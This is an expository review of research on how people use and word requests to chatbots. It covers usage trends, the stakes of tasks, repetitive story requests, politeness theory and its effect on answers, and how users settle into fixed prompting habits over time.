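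Use has changed since WildChat's first release ended in May 2024. Writing was the top use of ChatGPT in July 2024, with 34% of requests. In the latest figures it was down to 21.4%, and work had fallen from 51.6% of requests to 32.2%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Two sets of conversations from outside OpenAI show the same trend. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI paper but covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help dominated personal use early on, and that guidance and information seeking grew later. The European users who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues also asked about more topics over time, including health and mental health.

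Small changes in OpenAI's series are less reliable. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's 2025 study, shows information seeking growing from 14% to 24% of use, but Southern notes that the latest release shows a smaller increase than earlier data did. The release also excludes business accounts, people who gave an age under 18, people who opted out of training on their data, and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Some programmers have presumably moved to tools like Codex, so the low share for coding help doesn't show that they stopped asking for it. Image use, by contrast, has grown, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia at 7.8% of messages.

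The OpenAI and Rutgers figures are better evidence than WildChat of what most people ask chatbots for. WildChat's advantage is that outsiders can read the conversations and check the labels.

### How much depends on the answer

A request for help with an email could concern a lunch invitation or a resignation, and the topic alone won't distinguish them. Shao and colleagues therefore had a model judge the stakes of each conversation in their sample from Claude.ai. It considered how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. It then chose one of four levels:

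- **Ephemeral:** private and easy to undo, such as personal notes.
- **Operational:** moderate stakes within a team, such as an internal presentation.
- **Consequential:** affecting outsiders, hard to undo or costly, such as a delicate email to a client.
- **High-stakes:** irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects, such as a contract that creates legal liability.

The shares were 20%, 24%, 44% and 12%. These must be percentages of the 66% of conversations that contained a task to assess, because they add up to 100% without the other 34%. Shao and colleagues print the total of 249,834 conversations beside the figures, but a line in their introduction about "assessable conversations" fits the smaller denominator. As a share of all conversations, consequential tasks come to about 29% and high-stakes tasks to about 8%. A separate check of every conversation gave almost the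 same result for high-stakes tasks, finding them in 19,447 conversations, or 7.8%.

People bring Claude a good deal of work in which mistakes matter. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about 24% of its conversations in the top level. But the threshold for "consequential" work is low enough to include onboarding documents for new staff.

The scale also measures risk to an organisation better than risk to a person. Under its instructions, "pure Q&A with no deliverable" counts as having no task. A user who asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday doesn't want a document, so the model could easily put the conversation in that group. If the model does rate it, the rating is lower because the conversation is private. This may explain why personal health and lifestyle guidance scored lower on average than software development. In the Rutgers panel, 80% of health conversations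 asked a question and only 6% asked ChatGPT to write or produce something. If Claude's users are similar, the scale misses much of what is at stake in their health questions.

Shao and colleagues scored no conversations between people. The conversations usually used as human baselines have very little at stake, because the speakers are chatting about films, booking imaginary hotels or reading lines from a language course. The stakes could affect how people write. On Claude.ai, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and users took the answer unchanged in 21% and 13% of them, respectively. If a study finds that people are more careful or persistent with a chatbot than with a human partner, the difference may just come from comparing real problems with invented ones.

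The same study rated conversations on a scale of human agency, from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18.2%, the AI worked with little or no human input. That share was 58.7% for making presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that users keep ownership of their work. That seems right for someone who revises a draft six times. It is less convincing for medical guidance, where the user types every question but may depend entirely on the answers. The figure is also higher because a chatbot normally waits for the next prompt and because the sample excludes Claude's products for more independent work.

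Many users want to understand something as well as get it done. Claude taught in about 47% of all the conversations in the study, or 67% after excluding the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Academic coursework accounted for only 15% of the teaching conversations, a smaller share than either health or software.

### One story, thousands of times

The most prolific fiction user in WildChat's first release submitted the same opening, or one very like it, thousands of times over several months. It was a scripted scene in which Natsuki, a character from the 2017 video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, unexpectedly goes into labour. The user would stop in the middle of a line and leave GPT-3.5 to finish the scene. In one version, a friend finds a phone, an ambulance comes and the baby is healthy.

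Gupta and colleagues call such people "infinite story demanders" and distinguish them from "story cyclers", who rework one story for a while and then move on. One cycler had more than 900 conversations in eleven months. In dozens of these, the user asked for a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington. Thirteen of those conversations came in a row, with small changes to the story such as making her scarf magical.

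Repetition is common among the heaviest users. Gupta and colleagues grouped near-identical opening prompts and calculated a repetition rate for everyone with at least two fiction conversations. The rate averaged 42% across these users, 69% among the most active 2%, and 85% among the top ten. Part of this increase comes from how the rate is calculated, which is one minus the ratio of distinct groups to conversations. A user who sends the same prompt twice scores 50%, and one who sends it a hundred times scores 99%, so heavy users would score higher even if they were no more inclined to repeat themselves.

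Gupta and colleagues think that many of the users who requested the same scene thousands of times enjoy seeing the story come out differently each time, though they accept that some were dissatisfied with the results. The log can't settle the question because it records the requests but not what users thought of the answers.

Nothing people do with each other closely resembles this. Some people return to a favourite book obsessively, and Gupta and colleagues mention an audiobook listener who played the same trilogy for more than five hours a day. But a recording never changes, and nobody has to perform it again. A fan-fiction writer might take a request, and might write a second version, but would surely want to know what was wrong with the first. Writers also need time to write. In April 2025, a writer who had published a chapter every two weeks for years complained online that a devoted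 reader was feeding each chapter to ChatGPT to get a version of the next one immediately.

Word lists are unreliable for these stories for the same reason as for pasted emails. The Natsuki prompts consist largely of dialogue, and the panic, encouragement and cries for help in it are the characters', not the user's. Researchers who want to compare users' own politeness or emotion with a human baseline should first separate what users say to the chatbot from what they write for their characters.

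## How people word requests to a chatbot

A person bothered by a neighbour's music can say "Turn the music down", "Could you turn the music down?" or just "The music is too loud". Šekrst and Karlić use these examples to show how people soften requests. The plain command is the shortest and clearest, yet most people would avoid it with a neighbour. The best-known explanation for this, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, also gives a reason to expect people to be less polite to chatbots.

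### Face and the cost of asking

Brown and Levinson's theory, set out in a 1987 book, starts from the idea of face, the self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from interference. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it asks them to spend time or effort on something the speaker wants.

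Speakers can reduce this threat through negative politeness, which respects the listener's freedom, for example by apologising for the interruption or asking a question that the listener could answer with "no". They can also use positive politeness, which shows warmth or appreciation. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) illustrates the difference with two comments on someone's plan. One speaker uses negative politeness and is "somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal", while the other uses positive politeness, praising the person's creativity and suggesting building on it. A speaker can also hint, as in "The music is too loud", which lets the listener ignore the request without refusing it.

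Brown and Levinson put the amount of softening a request needs into a formula:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the request imposes by the standards of their culture. None of these has a unit, so nobody can calculate *W*, but the formula explains familiar differences. Someone who wants the salt can just say "Salt" to their sister, but a new employee who wants the director to give up a weekend has to word the request very carefully.

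Šekrst and Karlić argue that a chatbot has no face to threaten, so softening a request doesn't help get the task done. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the chatbot has no power over the user, and asking it to write a story doesn't impose on it. By this reasoning, users should give plain commands, and doing so wouldn't be rude.

However, people may be polite for reasons unrelated to the listener's face, such as habit, liking to think of themselves as polite, or believing that it gets better answers. Šekrst and Karlić also mention "futuristic caution", presumably the idea that a more powerful AI might one day remember who said "please". The argument about face can therefore be largely right even if people are still sometimes polite to chatbots. A better test is whether they soften a request less for a chatbot than they would for a person.

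### Requests to chatbots and requests to people

Companies often train service chatbots on transcripts of customers talking to people, so Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages customers sent to human service agents with messages customers sent to a chatbot. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Customers apparently gave the chatbot about as much information, but with less care for manners and grammar. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Informativeness and clarity differed by only half a percent, which could easily be chance, and emotional intensity didn't differ significantly either.

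The 14.5% figure is a relative difference between average scores on a politeness scale, not a difference in the number of polite words. If messages to the chatbot averaged 2.0, messages to people would have averaged 2.29. Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 4 would lower both averages by one point, and the same gap would then be 29%. Zhang and Yu published only relative differences, for privacy reasons, so the size of the gap in points is unknown. The scale also combines politeness with formality, so a stiff message without "please" could score well.

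The customers also weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person. Many companies let a chatbot handle simple problems and pass difficult ones to staff, and people may write more carefully about a difficult problem. The messages had nearly equal scores for informativeness and clarity, which suggests that they didn't differ much in substance, but staff may still have received the harder problems.

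Zhang and Yu describe an earlier study that comes closer to isolating the effect of what customers believe. In chat services that combine software with human agents, it compared customers who knew that people were involved with customers who didn't. Those who knew wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. This suggests that the speaker's own image matters as well as the listener's.

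*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on politeness with 1,684 participants. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), participants became less polite as a session went on, and the decline was faster with an AI than with another person. It was slower when the AI had a humanlike avatar.

The argument about face doesn't easily explain the avatar result. A picture doesn't give a chatbot feelings to hurt, so if people were polite only to protect the listener, it should have made no difference. The result fits better with Reeves and Nass's idea that people respond socially to human cues. The faster decline with an AI fits both explanations, since people may begin with their usual manners and drop them as they notice that nothing depends on being polite. Lazebnik and colleagues used a single model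 in mid-2024, when many participants would have had less practice with chatbots than people have now.

The largest comparison uses real prompts. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, took the opening messages of WildChat conversations and separated what users asked for from how they asked. They divided each message into four parts:

- **Request content:** what the user wants done, such as "transcribe the text".
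- **Context:** supporting material, including any pasted document.
- **Role:** a character or profession the chatbot should adopt.
- **Expression:** the words left over, such as "Hey, will you help me".

A small model divided up most of the requests, after three rounds of training on examples labelled by a person or a larger model. By the last round, the two models agreed on 87% of examples. After removing spam and simple factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had 211,414 requests from 18,964 users, a dataset they call ReCCRE. They then used the same method to divide up requests people made to each other in discussions between Wikipedia editors and in posts on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site.

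Expression made up a much smaller share of the text in WildChat than in either human collection, Wikipedia or StackExchange. One reason is that many WildChat users just type a command, such as "Write an article about jogging", which is all request content. But the difference remained when Zhu and colleagues looked only at conversational prompts, those with a greeting, a "please" or an "I" and "you". The two human collections closely resembled each other, although the sites are quite different.

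Pasted text probably exaggerates the gap, because a long document lowers the share of expression in a message, just as it lowers the rate of "please". Zhu and colleagues also found that WildChat users' expressions had a less varied vocabulary. Pasted text can't explain that difference, but repetition might, since someone who opens twenty prompts with "Can you write" will score low on variety.

The Wikipedia editors also had more reason to be careful, because they were asking volunteers for effort, in public, and might need their help again. All three terms in Brown and Levinson's formula were higher for them than for a WildChat user. The comparison therefore shows that people use less framing with a chatbot, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing that it is a machine from the effect of asking for something that takes no one any effort.

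### How often users are polite

Conversations on Claude.ai look very curt in the figures from Shao and colleagues. They used a model to sort each conversation into one of five categories by how the user addressed Claude.

| Label | Share of conversations | Definition, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 81.5% | terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of Claude's answers |
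| Neutral | 11.6% | matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers |
| Polite | 5.6% | "please", thanks, hedges or appreciation |
| Rude | 0.9% | dismissive, condescending or hostile |
| Deferential | 0.4% | excessively polite or apologetic |

The definitions of "blunt" and "neutral" overlap. "What is the capital of Peru?" is blunt because it is a bare request with no softening, and neutral because it is matter-of-fact and has no politeness markers. The annotator had to choose one label without instructions for such cases, so a claim that four in five users are blunt with Claude would mostly reflect how the annotator chose between the two. The safer figure combines both categories: in 93.1% of conversations, the user was neither noticeably polite nor rude.

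The 5.6% figure probably understates how many conversations contain a "please". Each conversation received a single label, which probably describes its main tone and misses occasional courtesies, so someone who gives ten commands and then writes "thanks" could easily count as blunt. In Šekrst and Karlić's prompts from 2025, 10.9% of individual requests to ChatGPT had some politeness marker, and the chance of at least one marker must be higher over a conversation of several prompts. However, the two studies cover different users of different chatbots.

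Shao and colleagues have no human baseline for these labels. Messages between people who work together every day might also be labeled mostly blunt, since a request like "send me the March figures" has no softening either. The low share of rude conversations shows more clearly that people, though blunt with chatbots, are seldom hostile to them. However, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its policies, which may have excluded some abuse.

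*Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026), a much smaller study, shows how much users differ. It examined 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with the help of a chat assistant, whose replies a hidden person wrote. A linguist marked each message for thanks, apologies, praise, types of request and similar features, and the researchers grouped the participants by how often they used each one. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" and mostly typed things like "next". Seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions with moderate courtesy, and one was "hyper-polite". Nobody was rude. People might well say "next" to a friend reading out a recipe too, so the sixteen weren't necessarily treating the assistant as a machine.

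The hyper-polite participant often thanked and praised the assistant, and was the only one to apologise to it, but never wrote "please". A study that counted only that word would have ranked the politest person in the group among the least polite. Elsweiler and colleagues also note that "please" is routine in British requests, while Americans often avoid it, so a log with more British users would look more polite even if everyone were equally polite in intent.

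*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) seems to show the opposite. The study counted polite words in about 295,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users wrote "please" and "thanks" more often than the models did, while the models apologised more often. Users also wrote "please" more often in their second message than in their first. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people first address the chatbot as a machine, then treat it more like a person after reading a humanlike answer.

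The comparison between users and models doesn't conflict with the other findings, because it doesn't measure how users would talk to people. Users have far more occasion to write "please" because they make the requests. A shop's customers probably say it more often than its staff do for the same reason, whether or not they are polite. Models apologise because they refuse requests or make mistakes.

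Schneider and colleagues found that the rate of polite words rose after the first message, while Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness faded during a session. The way Schneider and colleagues measured politeness makes these findings easier to reconcile. They divided the number of polite words by the length of the message, and users' later messages were shorter, so a single "please" produced a higher rate there. Thanks are also almost bound to increase after the first message, since a user can't thank a chatbot for an answer it hasn't given yet.

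Schneider and colleagues' method of removing automated prompts may also have made first messages look less polite. They removed conversations whose first prompts shared the same opening 25 characters. "Can you please write me a" is exactly 25 characters, so the filter could remove conversations from two people who asked for different things. "Write me a" leaves another 15 characters in which the prompts can differ. In addition, the rate of "please" dropped significantly after its jump in the second message, then levelled off. A change in how users think of the chatbot is therefore only one of several possible explanations, and Schneider and colleagues themselves call it a conjecture.

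### What users leave unsaid

Šekrst and Karlić found that prompts became less polite between 2023 and 2025. The share of directives with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% (158 of 977) to 10.9% (107 of 984), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. They counted "please", thanks, greetings, praise and phrases such as "could you" as politeness markers.

Requests in the same prompts also became less direct. Šekrst and Karlić call a request direct if it uses a command or an information question, and indirect if the chatbot has to work out that the user wants something done. Indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7% of directives because users were typing less and leaving the chatbot to infer the rest. Sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89, and pasted text with no instruction from 38 to 75. People often use hints and roundabout questions to soften requests to each other, but the indirect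 requests that people use to be polite, such as "Can you translate this song?", fell from 83 to 51.

The overall rise in indirectness depends heavily on whether fragments count as direct. Šekrst and Karlić count "translate song" as indirect because it isn't a complete sentence, but Elsweiler and colleagues say that a fragment such as "Next step" states the requested action directly. If fragments count as direct, direct requests fell only from 70.0% to 67.4%, instead of from 65.7% to 58.3%. The drop in polite questions and the growth of fragments are therefore firmer findings than the rise in indirectness.

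The biggest change was in the share of task requests that left the action unstated, which rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. A user might paste some code without saying whether to explain it or fix it, or write "to English" where an earlier user would have written "translate this to English". Part of this comes from follow-up messages such as "try again", which rely on what came before. But the share also rose in opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

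A request can leave the action unstated and still give plenty of information, as when someone pastes in a 2,000-word essay without an instruction and the likely task is fairly obvious. Zhang and Yu similarly found that customers gave a chatbot about as much useful information as they gave a person. Shao and colleagues rated how precisely Claude.ai users described what they wanted, from 1 for a vague goal to 6 for exact criteria. The average was 2.74 and the most common score was 2, a general direction without much precision. Requests became more precise as the stakes rose, by about a fifth between the least and the most serious tasks. Users seem to explain what they want when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and otherwise expect Claude to infer the rest.

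Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much a chatbot can infer. That seems plausible, since the models became better at it, but many people also started using ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025, and newcomers may write differently. Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time. Zhu and colleagues did this in WildChat and found that regular users changed their wording with experience, giving more context.

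Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample of prompts from Reddit communities where people discuss how to write them. These enthusiasts deliberately spell out the task and the format, and sometimes include worked examples. A log with many enthusiasts could therefore show prompts becoming more explicit while most people's were becoming less so.

### What politeness does to the answers

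Tone could affect a chatbot's replies even if the chatbot has no self-image to protect, because it has learned from text in which people answer polite and rude requests differently. Elsweiler and colleagues tested this with 18,000 simulated cooking conversations in which one model played the cook and another played the assistant. The cook used one of four styles they had found in real participants or a fifth, impolite style with insults and complaints. They used three small open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and counted the words and the separate useful facts, or "nuggets", in the assistant's replies.

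Depending on the model, cooks who asked many questions got replies 63% to 89% longer than hyper-efficient cooks did, but with only 21% to 38% more nuggets. Impolite cooks got replies 16% to 32% longer than polite and engaged cooks did, with roughly the same number of nuggets. Longer replies use more electricity. According to the paper's abstract, impolite cooks got up to 48% fewer nuggets per watt-hour than polite ones, but the figure calculated from the paper's results is 33%. The 48% is how many more nuggets per watt-hour polite cooks got than impolite ones.

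Tone alone doesn't explain these differences. The engaged style is mostly asking questions and the hyper-efficient style is mostly moving on to the next step, so the engaged style would be expected to get longer answers. An insult or a complaint also gives the assistant something else to respond to. The experiment is useful for estimating energy use when people behave in these ways, but it can't show what adding "please" to an otherwise identical question would do.

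Mehta and colleagues came closer to varying tone alone. They wrote 100 prompts in each of five tones, in English, Hindi and Spanish, and sent them to five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after an impolite one, which gave 22,500 answers. Software then scored every answer from 0 to 1 on eight qualities and averaged them. These are the averages across the five models:

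| Tone | How a prompt might begin | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand..." | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but..." | 0.598 | **0.547** | 0.522 |
| Plain command | "Explain..." | **0.628** | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know..." | 0.599 | 0.517 | **0.589** |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand..." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

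In English, plain commands did best, and the two polite tones did slightly worse than the two rude ones. The deferential tone did best in Hindi, while in Spanish the challenging tone did best for all five models. In English, the best tone also varied by model. Claude scored highest with friendly prompts and Llama with challenging ones.

Mehta and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that polite prompts improve answers by up to 11%. That figure seems to reflect the politeness of the earlier conversation rather than of the prompt itself. In English, Llama averaged 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one, a difference of about 11%. All five models did better in English after a polite conversation, but the difference was less than 2% for GPT-4o mini and Claude. A user who has been rude to a chatbot might therefore do better to start a new conversation than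 to apologise, although in Hindi and Spanish the effect varied from model to model.

The eight scores measure such things as grammar, readability and how closely each sentence relates to the next. None measures whether an answer is correct, so a fluent mistake could score well. One score uses a readability formula designed for English, so it is unwise to compare the columns with each other. The tones also aren't clearly separated. Mehta and colleagues present "Could you please" as positive politeness, but in Brown and Levinson's theory it is negative politeness, because it is a standard way of giving the listener room to refuse.

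Šekrst and Karlić cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that rude prompts could make models perform worse. Very respectful prompts didn't reliably help, and the best level of politeness depended on the language and the model. Companies have since replaced most of the models in all three studies, so a rule such as "always say please" or "never say please" would have little support today. The evidence gives users no reason to expect a worse answer from a plain command, at least in English.

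## How habits form with repeated use

People who talk about the same thing several times tend to settle on a name for it and then shorten it. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, describes experiments she ran with the psychologist Herbert Clark. Two people who couldn't see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. When the set included several fish, a speaker might call one of them "the rainbow fish with the curved back", and later just "the rainbow fish". The experimenters then took away the other fish, so "the fish" would have been enough. In 46% to 52% of cases, people still used exactly the same name as before, even though they had talked about an average of 11 other objects since last mentioning that one.

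Brennan and Clark call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two people to think of an object in a particular way. The pact is specific to the pair, so speakers who got a new partner after the other fish were gone were more likely to go back to "fish" than those who kept the same partner.

People also pick up a computer's words. In two later experiments, students put questions to what seemed to be a computer database. If a student asked which "college" somebody attended and the system answered about their "school", the student switched to the system's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. Brennan doubts that this is a pact, because most computers of the time couldn't negotiate over words, and people may have copied the system's words just to avoid errors.

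### Shared names between people and models

A language model can, in principle, work out with a partner which words to use. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 does so. Pairs of players took turns describing one of ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes, for their partner to pick out. They went through the set five times.

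| Pair | Correct choices, first round to last | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | from 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the last round |

Two people describing a figure usually agreed on an analogy, such as "the ice skater", and then shortened it. Two copies of GPT-5 described the figure's geometry at length and reused each other's words even more than people did. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was not significantly more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

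GPT-5 and its human partners made many more mistakes than human pairs, even when GPT-5 had instructions to be brief and use analogies. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions settled on short shared names for the figures. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures. That is plausible, but two copies of one model are a very favourable case. Pairing GPT-5 with a different company's model would test whether AI systems in general understand each other better than they understand people.

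The problem may also lie in how GPT-5 processes pictures, since two copies could misinterpret a picture in the same way and agree on a wrong description. A game without pictures would avoid this. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) introduces one in which the speaker describes a word such as "dustpan" and the listener picks it from four related words. Training may also help. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vaduguru and colleagues in which models did form conventions with human listeners after training that rewarded success and short messages.

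Tangrams have no ordinary names, so players have to invent them. Most prompts are about things that already have names, so users can shorten their prompts without first agreeing on what to call something. Schneider and colleagues suggest that later prompts in a conversation are shorter and simpler because people put more effort into the first. But a follow-up such as "make it funnier" can also be short because the chatbot can still use the earlier messages.

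### How quickly wording settles

On WildChat's site, each conversation started afresh, so the chatbot couldn't keep its side of a pact from one conversation to the next. Any habit that lasted was the user's own. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for such habits in the opening prompts of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users. They reused the method from *Show or Tell?* that separates a task from the words around it. These are one user's seven conversations, in order:

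| | Words around the task | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Please" | write a Python program |
| 2 | "please", "Then" | show a Java class and add a function |
| 3 | "i need" | an email template for school |
| 4 | none | song lyrics |
| 5 | none | the roles of customer service, in 60 simple words |
| 6 | none | a story, in 100 simple words |
| 7 | none | the key ideas of a pasted article, in 60 simple words |

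By the fourth conversation, the user was writing only the task. The user then developed a new habit of demanding simple words and a fixed length. The last prompt was still long because it contained a whole article, so only the wording around the task became shorter.

To measure this for everyone, Zhu and colleagues replaced each task with a placeholder and had a model turn the remaining template into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The distance between two templates is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so identical templates have a distance of 0. A template counted as a new type if it was at least 0.125 away from all the types the user had tried before. The tasks went through the same procedure. For the 2,032 most regular users, the average number of types after *i* conversations closely followed these curves:

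tasks ≈ 0.645 × *i* + 0.898

wordings ≈ 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, the average user had tried about 4.1 kinds of task and 2.2 wordings. After twenty, the average user had tried about 13.8 kinds of task and 3.5 wordings. The number of wordings keeps growing, but doubling the number of conversations adds only about 0.7 of a wording.

The low number of wordings depends partly on the cutoff of 0.125. Templates from two different users were only about 0.156 apart on average, so many templates by different people would also count as the same type. The slowdown is more reliable, because it appeared with cutoffs from 0.075 to 0.175. Users also didn't become more like each other as they gained experience, which suggests they weren't all discovering the same best way to write a prompt.

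### Whether the first prompts shape the later ones

Zhu and colleagues argue that prompting is path-dependent, meaning that small early choices determine what people do later. They compared users who had written a given word or phrase in their first five conversations with users who hadn't. Those who had written "please" used it in 29% of their later opening prompts, and the others in 2.5%. Across 13 such words and phrases, the early users' rate was 5.7 to 49.4 times as high, with the largest ratio for "hi". For the letter "b", which is unrelated to style, the ratio was only 2.2.

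Stable differences between people would produce ratios like these even if early prompts had no influence on later ones. Suppose one user in ten writes "please" in 60% of prompts, the rest write it in 1%, and nobody changes. About 99% of the frequent users and 5% of the rest will write it at least once in their first five prompts. As a group, the users who do so will write it in about 42% of their later prompts and everyone else in about 1.1%, a 39-fold difference.

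Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression:

log-odds of using the word = β₀ + β₁*E* + β₂*k* + *b*

Here *E* is 1 if the user wrote the word in the first five conversations and 0 if not, *k* is the number of the conversation, and *b* is the user's personal tendency to use the word. For "please", the estimate of β₁ meant that users who wrote it early had 79 times the odds of writing it later. But *E* and *b* both stay the same throughout a user's history, so the regression can separate their effects only under the assumption that they are unrelated, and people who tend to say "please" are more likely to say it early. The result shows that users are consistent, but not that their first attempts made them so. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning new users different example prompts and checking months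 later whether their wording still differs.

Switching models might make people reconsider how they word their prompts. Zhu and colleagues looked at 246 users who tried GPT-4 after gaining experience with GPT-3.5. Their last few GPT-3.5 prompts were worded almost identically to each other, but their first GPT-4 prompts were typically at a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 from those, about as much variation as new users show. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a return to exploration. Similarly, the card players dropped a pact when they got a new partner.

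However, a user who switched once to a new wording and then stuck to it would produce the same gap. The GPT-4 prompts would show exploration only if they also differed from each other. People may also have saved GPT-4 for harder tasks that needed different prompts. Evidence from the whole site is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report in *Show or Tell?* that users' wording became less varied when one new version of GPT-4 arrived, but much more varied around another change of models in March 2024.

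### The same people over months and years

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual users change little. They compared the first and last quarters of each Bing Copilot user's active days, excluding anyone with fewer than four active days. Sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task rose by at most 2%. The completion figure is weak evidence because two people labelling the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time.

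Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the same six months. Most of that change came from newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users as soon as they arrived. The heaviest users also wrote more complex prompts and brought more professional tasks from the start. A change in average use over time could therefore look like learning when only the mix of users has changed. The fall in politeness between 2023 and 2025 could also reflect a change in who was using chatbots.

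The donated ChatGPT histories cover a longer period, from January 2023 to October 2025. Karnam and colleagues counted how often people addressed ChatGPT as they might a person, mostly by calling it "you" and sometimes with "please" or slang. People did this in 20% to 30% of their messages throughout, while the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to 60%. As in the other two studies, people's way of asking stayed fairly stable, even when the chatbot's way of answering changed.

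The evidence is mixed on whether people's range of uses grows over time. Copilot users had 10% to 30% fewer kinds of purpose and subject in their last quarter than in their first. In WildChat, the range grew for light and moderate users, while the heaviest users showed no significant change. The ChatGPT donors' average topic diversity, measured by the Shannon index, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If Karnam and colleagues used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to five or six.

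Some of these differences may come from how often people used the chatbots. Someone who has three conversations in a month can't reach a diversity above 1.1, so heavier use alone would raise the donors' scores. The Copilot measure counts distinct purposes and would likewise fall if people had fewer conversations. ChatGPT also gained voice and image features during the longer period, which gave people new uses for it. The donors' monthly averages include people who started later, so newcomers may also explain some of the growth.

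One habit did change, as the donors began following ChatGPT's suggestions more often. The share of conversations in which they accepted at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. ChatGPT was making more suggestions by then, so they had more to accept. Accepting one can take a single word, which would shorten people's messages even if they worded their own requests as before.

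### Why people keep to the same wording

People who keep using a chatbot settle into less varied wording, and the decline in variety is not just a result of more experimental users leaving. Zhu and colleagues checked this indirectly by shuffling the order of each user's conversations. The same people still contributed to every point on the curve, so a decline caused by departures would have remained, but it nearly disappeared. The users who stayed longest had also written more varied prompts than the rest at the start, so their presence would make later prompts look more varied. However, Zhu and colleagues left out anyone with three conversations or fewer, and the donors all had at least 100, so how people word prompts when they try a chatbot twice and give up remains largely unknown.

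Better models can explain only part of how these habits form. They may be why people left more unsaid in 2025 than in 2023, as Šekrst and Karlić suggest. But WildChat users settled on a few wordings within about five conversations, probably before most of them had seen a new model. The regular users in *Show or Tell?* also gave more context as they gained experience. If the only change had been that models needed less instruction, they would have given less.

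The remaining explanations, habit and satisfaction with a good enough answer, are hard to tell apart. A chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost any prompt, so a user who gets a mediocre summary may assume that is the best the model can do. Zhu and colleagues see this as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough rather than looking for the best. Accepting the first answer may also be sensible, since there is little evidence that rewording a plain command improves the answer.

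WildChat contains no ratings, so it can't show whether people were content or just didn't think of asking differently. A chatbot company could find out by occasionally rewording a user's prompt and showing the new wording and its answer alongside the original answer. If users who preferred the second answer adopted the new wording, they had probably kept the old one because its answers seemed good enough. If they went on writing as before, habit would be the better explanation.

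## How far each side adopts the other's language

People tend to pick up each other's way of talking. The psychologist Howard Giles described this for accents in 1973, and the idea grew into communication accommodation theory. According to the summary of the theory in *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching*, speakers can converge (become more like their partner), diverge (become less like them) or keep their own style. Only converging counts as accommodation here.

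Giles explained accommodation by social motives, with people converging to be liked or understood and diverging to keep their distance. In 2004, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a more mechanical explanation, called priming. Hearing a word or a type of sentence makes it easier to produce, so partners come to talk alike without trying. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, point out that the difference matters with chatbots. A chatbot has no social motives, but its words could still prime the user's.

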